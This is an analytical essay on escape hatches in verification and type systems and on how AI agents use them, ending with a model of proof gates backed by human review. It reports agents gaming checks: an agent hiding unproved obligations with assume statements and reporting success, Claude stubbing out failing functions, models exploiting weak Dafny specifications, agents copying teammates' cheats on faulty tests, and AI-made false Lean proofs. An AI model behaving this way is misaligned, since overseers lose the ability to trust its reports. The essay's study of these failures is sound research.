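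The Linux kernel's first CVE for Rust code, CVE-2025-68260, followed in December 2025. It was in a Rust version of Binder, the driver that Android programs use to communicate with each other. The driver kept a linked list, and an unsafe block removed items from it. In a SAFETY comment, the developers argued that an item could only be in its owner's list or in no list. But another function moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock that protected them, and worked through the temporary list. If a second thread removed an item during that last step, both threads could change the same links at once, which could crash the kernel. The developers fixed the bug by making that function take items directly from the original list.

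The comment was plausible, and a reviewer could have checked it against the unsafe block and found nothing wrong. The mistake was in how another function handled the list, as with the 31 bugs Qin and colleagues traced to safe code. The kernel's maintainers also issued 159 CVEs for C code on the day of the announcement. The kernel has far more C than Rust, so these counts don't show which language has the lower CVE rate.

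### Whether `any` leads to bugs

This question is harder to test in TypeScript, because its checker is unsound even in code without escape hatches. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) compared 604 JavaScript and TypeScript projects on GitHub. The TypeScript projects had better code quality by automated measures, but about 21% of their commits (recorded changes to the code) were bug fixes, compared with 13% in the JavaScript projects.

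The TypeScript projects that used `any` more often tended to have worse code quality and take longer to fix bugs, but these correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.26. The use of `any` did not correlate significantly with the share of commits that fixed bugs.

This doesn't show that `any` is harmless. A bug fix may correct a wrong price or a button in the wrong place, which type checkers aren't designed to prevent. The share of bug fixes also depends on how a team divides and labels its work. Researchers would have to trace individual wrong values back to where they entered the program to test whether type errors come through `any`. A language with casts records this information as blame, but TypeScript erases it.

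### Faults in verified programs

Researchers have traced individual faults in programs with machine-checked proofs. One such program is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers they tested.

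Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in its front end, an early stage of compilation that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of certain numbers. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the resulting code. They found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. After about six processor-years of testing, they could not make a later version of CompCert produce wrong code.

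Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) obtained a similar result for programs that run across several computers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* examined three of these, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
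| The verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. One of the tool bugs caused the tool to report that verification had succeeded even if the prover crashed. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, even though unverified systems often have bugs in their protocols.

A more recent test used AI to look for faults. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and verified it in Lean. One of its theorems states that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes giving a Claude agent the code without its theorems or documentation, so that the agent would not find out the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers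 for about 19 hours, testing the program almost 106 million times.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. That error affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The fuzzers also found that a small archive that listed a false, enormous file size could make lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The developers had proved no theorems about the part of lean-zip that reads archives, so this crash didn't contradict their proofs.

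Testing can't show that the verified parts of these programs have no bugs, but the pattern is strong because the same methods kept finding faults in the unverified code next to them. Most of that code consisted of whole components that the proofs never covered, rather than escape hatches in the sense of marked lines within a checked program. A search for unfinished proofs would not find it.

### Two false proofs in Lean

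Two false proofs that Lean accepted in 2026 show the difference between a declared exception and a fault in the checker.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a very short "proof" that received the usual blue ticks in Lean's editor. For an extreme input, Lean's logical definition of a text function gave a different answer from the compiled version. The "proof" used this contradiction to derive the theorem.

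The proof had to use `native_decide` to bring in the compiled answer, so its list of axioms included one beyond the three standard ones, as Lean's design intends. The kernel had made no mistake, and a reader who ran the command to list the axioms would have known that the proof relied on the compiler. Trail of Bits found the problem while using an AI model to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it completely within five days.

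On July 25, Ramana Kumar published the other false proof, an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the list of axioms was empty.

The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, which Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of type definition. Writing the definition as ordinary Lean code would have produced an error, because an earlier stage of Lean checks that part. But a program can send a definition straight to the kernel, and the kernel is supposed to reject bad definitions whatever the earlier stages do. Three days after Kumar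 published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour.

De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The distinction matters for repairing Lean, but not for someone relying on the proof, because the trusted base includes both the logic and the program that checks proofs.

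The disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the disproof used both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before the report on Lean's, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the kernel bug could get a false proof past even `comparator`, the strongest of Lean's four levels of checking.

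### More kernel bugs and a dispute about second checkers

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. A few days before the disproof appeared, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for another kernel soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with an AI model's help. That bug did not affect `comparator`. After the Collatz disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a specialised AI to search the kernel and found several more mistakes. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited them.

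The results were less reassuring for two further kernel bugs, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). OpenAI's internal models produced false proofs using both bugs. Nanoda rejected the proofs that used one bug but accepted the proof that used the other. The same release repaired a runtime fault that could also lead to a false proof on a computer with enough memory. It also required a newer version of a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean calculate wrongly.

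Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the design of Lean's kernel, which has built-in support for complicated type definitions. In proof assistants such as HOL Light, users construct similar features from a few simple principles. That takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem, because the construction is outside the kernel. Paulson, who has long worked on Isabelle, acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems.

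Lean's history gives this argument some support. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a kernel for Lean, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's kernel added features for speed, including the kind of type definition behind the Collatz bug, and soundness bugs came with them. But nobody searched Lean 3's kernel with the AI models of 2026, so its clean record may partly reflect how few people were looking.

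Paulson also doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and nanoda had also missed the Collatz disproof. De Moura draws the opposite lesson, because fooling both kernels required two separate bugs and an out-of-date version of nanoda. Selsam's later finds support de Moura, since nanoda rejected proofs that Lean's kernel would have accepted. But they don't fully resolve Paulson's doubt, because people were already hunting for those bugs, and the August case shows that two kernels can accept the same false proof.

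Lean's developers have since added more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has a proof that everything it accepts is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche can check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz bug, but it assumes that set theory is consistent and was itself checked by the official kernel. Bugs in the compiler or runtime used to build con-leche could still cause errors, so the developers used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to let a false proof through.

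### Could a false proof escape notice?

Experts had good reason to examine the claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, because a real one would have been major news. Lean specialists disagree about whether experts would find a better-hidden trick, but even the optimists expect more soundness bugs.

The pessimists worry mainly about volume, because an AI system can hide a few suspicious lines in a proof too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and de Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million. Rechecking proofs with outside kernels, the current method, does not yet work at that scale. Even the basic check can be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof. Anthropic had to provide a machine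 with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The optimists argue that such tricks need unusual operations, which a simple text search can often find. Experts can also export a proof to a file that cannot run code and examine its contents in many ways. A trick that gets past the kernel may still fail another check, as the Collatz definition would have failed one in ordinary source code.

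These methods work well once someone suspects a problem. They offer less protection for a dull lemma deep inside a large project, which an expert may never look at. For ordinary work, routinely checking proofs with several up-to-date kernels is probably a better defence, because it doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A statement can also be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though anyone trying to prove it would soon discover the mistake, because no proof exists.

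A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote such a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version requires only that subtracting the even number from the sum of the two primes gives 0. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, the answer is 0 instead of a negative number, so 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof used no added axioms, and all six kernels in an online version of `comparator` accepted it.

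Karazoupis set out to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Xena has some evidence about a related problem, which is Lean code that proves less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 (13%) of 290 theorems with such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper came with a checked proof could easily think the proof covered the main claim.

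Checking a statement can also be a large job. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups has a short main statement, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. That reasoning would not have helped with Karazoupis's statement, which was wrong in a way that made it easier to prove.

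### Which failures an audit of hatches can reach

The failures in these cases come from declared exceptions, undeclared faults in the checker or the rest of the trusted base, and wrong specifications. Auditing escape hatches works best against declared exceptions. For example, one command exposed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Rust, the audit has to include the safe code that each unsafe block relies on, or it will miss mistakes like the one in Binder.

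A list of escape hatches will not reveal an undeclared fault in the checker. People found the faults in Lean by attacking the kernel, testing the runtime and comparing the results of different kernels. Unverified components such as CompCert's front end are an intermediate case. Their developers knew that no proof covered them, so an audit could have included them by listing everything outside the proof as well as the marked exceptions.

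An audit of escape hatches can't find a wrong specification either, because the proof may not use any escape hatches. Someone who knows what the statement should mean has to read it, and trying a few examples also helps. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture passed six kernels, but anyone who checked which two primes it gave for 20 would have seen the problem.

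## How do AI systems use escape hatches?

People who use an escape hatch are usually responsible for the result. A Rust programmer who writes an `unsafe` block may have to fix the bug it causes, and a NASA manager who signs a waiver may have to defend it after an accident. An AI agent doesn't face these consequences. If developers train it to satisfy a checker, or a user tells it to get a program to compile, it can earn the same reward by using an escape hatch as by finding a correct solution, with much less work. Agents might therefore use escape hatches more often than people do, and in cases where a careful person would not.

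### Agents and TypeScript's `any`

The most direct comparison of AI agents with people is *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026). It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The researchers started with a public dataset of 33,596 TypeScript pull requests by agents and 5,080 by people, and used a text search and then an AI model to select those that changed types. They counted how often each one added the keyword `any`.

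| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Requests studied | 545 | 269 |
| Average additions of `any` per request | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 11.6% | 72.1% |

Agents added `any` nine times as often as people per request, but not necessarily per line of code. Their requests also used at least twice as many kinds of advanced type feature, which suggests they contained more type-related code in general. The number of `any` uses added varied so much between requests that the two averages are only about a third of a standard deviation apart, so a few requests with many uses may account for much of the gap.

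Differences in the work could explain some of it too. Some requests in the sample were made to replace `any` with a specific type, and people may have made more of those. Projects that welcome agents may also have looser type rules. Lee and colleagues did not match requests by task or project, so they can't separate these effects from the agents' own tendencies. The agents also differed from each other. Cursor added about five uses of `any` for every two it removed, while GitHub Copilot tended to remove more than it added.

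Among requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's. Across all requests, they accepted agents' requests 1.8 times as often as people's, but most of the human requests had been neither accepted nor rejected. Lee and colleagues warn that agents and people may have worked on different tasks. The kind of task does seem to affect acceptance. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that maintainers accepted agents' security-related requests less often than their other requests, and took longer to review them.

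To find out whether reviewers overlook `any`, researchers would need to compare similar requests with and without it. The data also dates from October 2025 or earlier, so it describes agents much weaker than current ones.

### Unsafe code in AI-written Rust

The evidence on unsafe Rust comes mainly from AI translations of code in other languages, with no comparable group of human programmers. *AdaTrans* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to translate C programs into Rust. Only 1.19% of its successful translations contained an unsafe block. This amounted to one program in each run, usually one whose C original kept lookup tables in global variables that any function could change. The model copied that design instead of using one of Rust's safe alternatives.

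The paper attributes the low rate to the tool's library of repair examples, but the same kind of model without the tool had a similar rate, 1.05%. By contrast, c2rust, a rule-based translator, put 98% of its lines in unsafe blocks. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) covers larger projects and reports that less than 3% of lines were unsafe on two benchmarks. The models' low rates suggest that they don't use `unsafe` whenever they can.

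AI systems use escape hatches more when a program has to work closely with C or C++. The largest example is Bun, an Anthropic-owned program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator had Claude translate more than half a million lines of it from Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering roughly 4% of the code, about the same share as in Android's Rust. Most of the `unsafe` blocks are a single line that calls a C library or handles a pointer from C++.

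However, according to Bun's AI-produced *Rust codebase audit* (2026), safe code could replace about 9,300 of the 13,365 unsafe blocks, while the rest would have to stay. The replaceable blocks are there partly because Sumner asked for a close copy of the Zig code and planned to reduce the unsafe code later. The audit's first recommended step is to repair functions that are marked safe but aren't, which would not change the number of unsafe blocks.

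Claude also took shortcuts that can't be found by searching for a keyword. When Sumner asked it to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do what the functions were meant to do. It also began writing long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. A SAFETY comment is useful partly because a programmer has to think to write it, but a model can produce a plausible one with almost no effort.

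The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* shows that the translation instructions barred Claude from a related shortcut, using raw pointers merely to silence the borrow checker.

### An agent that assumed what it could not prove

Stronger evidence of misuse comes from SPARK, the verification language in which an assume statement makes the prover accept a claim without proof. For example, a program that stores a value in a buffer must not write outside it:

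```ada
pragma Assume (Index in Buffer'Range);
Buffer (Index) := Value;
```

The prover must normally show that `Index` is within the buffer, but the first line keeps this check off the list of failures even if the index is wrong.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using coding agents to write and verify security software, including encryption and secure messaging. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. In the first attempt at ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers, the agent could not prove some proof obligations. It bypassed them with assume statements and reported success.

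Human review caught this, and the agent's standing instructions now forbid using assume statements to hide weak code. The agent stopped doing so, but it then began marking many pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof entirely. Both hatches are easy to find with a search, but the rule named only one, so the agent could still use the other to make the failures disappear.

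Philipp did not completely ban `SPARK_Mode => Off`, because some code needs it. For instance, SPARK can't model the operating system's source of random numbers or its network connections. The project therefore relies on written instructions and human review. As a compromise, a script could accept the setting only in a short list of files approved by people. That seems feasible, since the project already keeps such code in separate packages.

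The paper shows that the agent did this but does not count how often. The reviewer also had an advantage over reviewers of ordinary code, because an assume statement in place of a proof is suspicious even to someone who doesn't understand the surrounding cryptography.

### Exploiting a weak specification

A model can also satisfy a verifier without using a hatch, if the specification doesn't require enough. Both of these Dafny methods are supposed to return the largest number in a list, and both return the first one instead:

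```dafny
// Full specification, but a hatch skips the proof.
method LargestA(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  assume false;
}

// No hatch, but the specification is too weak.
method LargestB(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
{
  m := s[0];
}
```

A search for `assume` finds the fault in the first method but not in the second, where the proof is genuine.

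In a master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model to write programs from a problem description and a formal specification. A program earned 1 point if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. A filter gave no points to programs that changed the specification or used common escape hatches such as `assume false`.

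On tasks kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The thesis reports this as an increase from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the score includes partial credit for compiling, so the share of programs that passed verification at the peak must have been between about 53% and 58%.

Tan then examined outputs for five of the held-out tasks and found that the model was exploiting weaknesses in the specifications. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another task, about the area of a farm, included a function in its specification that calculated the answer, and the model called that function.

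Outside training, the cowbell program would mislead anyone who relied on its proof, because it gives wrong answers. The farm program is correct, and a human programmer might well have written the same thing, but it reveals little about whether the model can solve a hard problem. Five tasks are too few to establish how much of the improvement came from either kind of program.

To remove such tasks, Tan had an AI model rate each one for difficulty, for how closely its specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. This left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks in a larger collection. When Tan repeated the training on these, the average score on the held-out tasks reached only 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower score doesn't measure how much the model had been exploiting weak specifications.

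In a later experiment, the model had up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after a failure. By the end of training, it solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4% at the start. The thesis compares this with the earlier 9.7%, but the gain isn't due to the error messages alone, because the later experiment also used a model about four times as large and a different measure of success. Nearly all the successful programs passed on the first attempt.

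The filter worked as a ban on escape hatches, but it could not make the specifications complete. Specifications can also be incomplete when an agent shows no sign of seeking a shortcut. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of a session key for SSH, a system for connecting securely to other computers. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with a widely used SSH program.

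### How an accepted cheat spreads

In the examples so far, each agent used a hatch or a weak specification on its own. Agents that work in teams can also see what others did without being caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each included one faulty test, comparable to a test that requires a program that adds 2 and 2 to return 5. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

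In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. These results are from several experiments with the same OpenAI model, so small differences between rows don't mean much:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
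| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that was accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. Of 68 lone agents that saw no cheat but read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, which supports the first explanation. Many agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", which suggests that a working example can encourage cheating even without approval.

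The effect carried over to new problems but may not last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 7 percentage points (39% against 32%).

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An earlier study that Vaid cites found that a previous Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so Opus 5.5's result may not hold for other versions or tasks.

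These experiments suggest that agents who can read past approvals may treat an approved exception as a precedent and try something similar. Shuttle managers similarly cited earlier assessments of foam strikes to justify the next flight. Reversing a bad approval helped, but two thirds of the agents still copied the cheat. A warning worked much better when it came before the approval than after it.

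The comparison has limits. In most of the experiments, an automatic test gave the approval and the instructions clearly forbade the cheat. Vaid did not test what agents do after a person approves a legitimate exception and explains why. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Bans, proofs and audits

Developers can ban declared hatches mechanically, with tools such as Tan's filter or Lean's `comparator`. Bans suit benchmarks because the tasks are meant to be solvable without a hatch, so rejecting every use does little harm. But a ban on unsafe code doesn't cover libraries, so Momeu and Sen's `ssh2` example still causes undefined behaviour even though its first line forbids unsafe code.

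AI can also reduce the need for hatches by finding missing proofs. In Philipp's project, the prover accepted 49,280 obligations, nearly all for code that agents had written. The automatic solvers could not prove two mathematical facts, one of them needed for ML-KEM. This time the agent proved them in Isabelle, whose kernel checked each step, instead of assuming them. One encryption module took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had taken roughly six weeks to build something similar by hand. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries provide similar evidence on a larger scale.

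*KaPilot* (2026) uses language models to write specifications for unsafe Rust, so that the model checker Kani can verify code that previously relied on a comment. This could turn many informal obligations into checked ones, provided the language model doesn't make the specifications too weak.

AI auditors can find unnecessary hatches as well as bad ones. When Momeu and Sen asked agents to look for unsafe code that safe code could replace, a single audit produced 28 findings, each with a change that removed the unsafe code and still passed the library's tests. Across their main study, an AI judge rated only one of 838 findings false. The agents were less reliable at providing evidence. The researchers' standards required each finding to cover one fault and include proof, such as a program that triggered it. At most 51% of findings met these standards when the agents had no explicit rules,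 compared with at least 74% when they did.

Momeu and Sen also tested whether pressure to succeed would make the agents invent faults. They chose a library in which earlier audits had found few problems and set a target that the agents could not meet. Both models reported only one or two findings per audit, all of them real, and reported missing the target.

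## What does this predict for AI proof gates with human fallback?

A coding agent can write `assume` or `any` without approval, but under a proof gate with a human fallback, a person must approve each unproved action. The protection this adds depends on how many requests reach that person and how many of the harmful ones the person refuses.

### Current proposals

George Necula introduced the underlying idea in 1997 as *proof-carrying code*. A program arrives with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys the receiving computer's safety rules, and the computer runs it only if the proof is valid. The program's author has to find the proof, and the computer's owner doesn't have to trust the author. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called *guaranteed safe AI*. It needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that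 proves the AI system's output meets the specification.

Several designs from 2026 apply the idea to what AI agents produce or do. Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) give the rule in its most general form in *No Certificate, No Execution*. An agent proposes a *trace*, which lists the steps it intends to take and the evidence and approvals behind them. A separate checker returns a certificate, rejects the trace, or escalates it to a stronger checker or a person. The system executes only certified traces. The researchers prove that every trace the system executes is permitted, which follows directly from assuming that the checker is sound and that nothing runs without a certificate. They report no experiment.

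*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* uses the word "proof" more loosely. Its certificate records what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved the action and what happened, so that an auditor can replay the decision. The certificate is not a mathematical proof that the action is safe. The system can allow an action, simulate it first, ask a person or block it. Its developer, Zexun Wang, tested it on 96 cases built from 24 templates. The system sent 29.2% of the cases to a person, simulated 20.8% and blocked 25%, and every decision matched the intended one. Wang has not released the cases, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were. For some of the software it connects to, the system can only record actions after they happen, so it doesn't work as a gate there.

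*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes a system with a proof but no human fallback. Moon and Varshney used the verification language Dafny on PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out the actions a language model chooses. The proof assumes the model could return any action, and shows that the framework still reads files only inside one folder, calls only approved tools, and stops after a set number of steps. The framework rejects all other actions. An AI pipeline wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents in four runs, and Dafny accepted all of them. The researchers also ran the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

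*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each action an AI agent tries to take against rules written in Lean. The researchers proved once that the checking procedure applies the rules correctly, so the system doesn't need a new proof for each action. It refuses by default, but some rules allow an action if the customer confirms it. In simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents took at least 33 actions that the rules forbid, while guarded agents took none. Another AI model played the customer, so the test doesn't show how carefully real customers would read a confirmation request.

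VeriWeave Govern checks rules and documents instead of proofs, and sends any unfamiliar action to a person. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (*VeriWeave Govern*, 2026) tested it on 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled the scenarios independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave allowed nothing that they would have sent for review or denied. But of the 50 scenarios it sent for review, they would have allowed 30 outright.

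Human approval has two roles in these designs. Sometimes a rule requires it, as in Oracle's example that nobody may shut down a production server without an approved change request. The gate must still establish that the approval exists and that the action obeys every other rule. Only the other role, human fallback, is an escape hatch, because there approval replaces the missing proof and the person takes on the whole obligation.

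### A model of the fallback queue

Suppose an agent proposes *N* actions. A share *u* of them have no proof, *H* are harmful, and reviewers refuse a share *d* of the harmful actions they see. If the gate is sound and its rules cover the harm, no harmful action can have a proof. All *H* harmful actions therefore go to the fallback queue, where reviewers approve *H*(1 − *d*) of them on average.

Let *N* be 10,000, *u* be 5% and *H* be 5. The reviewer then sees 500 requests, of which 495 are harmless. The permission-prompt experiment suggests that *d* is 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. On average, 4.15 of the five harmful actions get through at 17%, and 4.75 at 5%.

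If a person reviewed all 10,000 actions and caught the same share of harmful ones, the same number would get through. The gate saves 9,500 reviews but stops no harmful actions by itself, because it sends them all to the reviewer. It reduces harm only if the reviewer uses the saved time to check the remaining 500 actions more carefully.

Better proving has the same limit. If a stronger prover cuts *u* from 5% to 1%, the queue falls from 500 to 100. The requests that leave the queue are all harmless, because no proof exists for the harmful ones. The reviewer then sees one harmful request in 20 instead of one in 100 and may catch more of them, but if *d* stays the same, the harm does too.

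A gate can do better if it also refuses some actions outright. Some harmful actions clearly break a rule, and a checker can verify this as mechanically as it verifies that others comply. The table compares several changes, with *d* held at 17%.

| Case | Requests to review | Harmful requests among them | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 5 | 4.15 |
| Better proving: *u* falls to 1% | 100 | 5 | 4.15 |
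| Better proving, but twice as much work: *N* = 20,000, *u* = 2.5%, *H* = 10 | 500 | 10 | 8.30 |
| The gate refuses three of the five harmful actions outright | 497 | 2 | 1.66 |
| No fallback: the gate refuses everything unproved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row may be the most realistic result of better proving. If proofs become easier to find, people will probably give agents more work. In that case, the queue doesn't grow, but twice as many harmful actions get through.

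The 5% in the starting case may be too low. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* sent 29% of its test cases to a person, and VeriWeave sent 33%. Both test sets deliberately included many difficult cases, so neither figure predicts the rate in ordinary use. At 30%, the reviewer would see 3,000 requests.

### How the assumptions can fail

The model applies only if the rules cover every harm. Otherwise, a harmful action can have a valid proof and never reach the reviewer. Suppose two of the five harmful actions fall outside the rules. At 17% detection, those two and 2.49 of the other three get through, for a total of 4.49. LeanGuard doesn't check what the agent tells a customer, and its tests included attacks that caused harm this way. In customer-service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

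Harm can also come from a sequence of permitted steps. In an example from Liu Yanglet and colleagues, a privacy rule allows five queries to a protected database within a set period. An agent makes six, each permitted on its own. A gate that checks each query separately would let all six through.

A specification can also cover less than it appears to. In one variant of Moon and Varshney's pipeline, the AI system could see the program's code while writing the rules. Their template had no field for what one agent did, so the system left the nearest field empty. The safety rule then applied to nothing, and Dafny accepted the whole specification.

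The checker may also be unsound, as Lean's kernel was in the summer of 2026. A false proof is worse for a gate than a missing one, because nobody reviews an action that has a proof.

The model treats *d* as fixed, but it probably depends on the length of the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of reviews multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. At five minutes each, 500 reviews take about 42 hours. One person with six hours a day for reviews could do 72 a day. To finish all 500 in a day, that person would have to decide one every 43 seconds.

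*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a limit and then becomes less reliable with each further request. With a limit of 25 requests, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%, even though the system allowed the rest automatically. Turan assumed the fatigue, so these results are not evidence about real people. A proof gate can do better than the simulated system by refusing unproved actions when its reviewer is busy, which reduces the reviewer's workload without letting anything dangerous through.

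Finally, *H* may not be fixed. An agent that learns which requests people approve could send more harmful ones.

### Predictions

Each prediction below is well supported if it is based on a large direct measurement or several precedents that agree, weakly supported if the evidence is indirect, and conjecture if it rests mainly on reasoning.

**The number of requests will grow as people use agents more.** This is well supported by two precedents. Rust crates with unsafe code became more numerous even as their share fell, and the Shuttle's waivers built up again after a purge. We can only conjecture whether the share of actions without a proof will fall too. Stronger provers would reduce it, but people may also give agents harder tasks with less precise rules.

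**Users will replace separate decisions with standing permissions.** This is also well supported. Anthropic reports that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that automatically allows some commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. If a proof gate offers a similar option, many people will use it. The evidence that these permissions will then go unreviewed for years is weak, because it comes mainly from Shuttle waivers, which were much harder to replace than a software setting.

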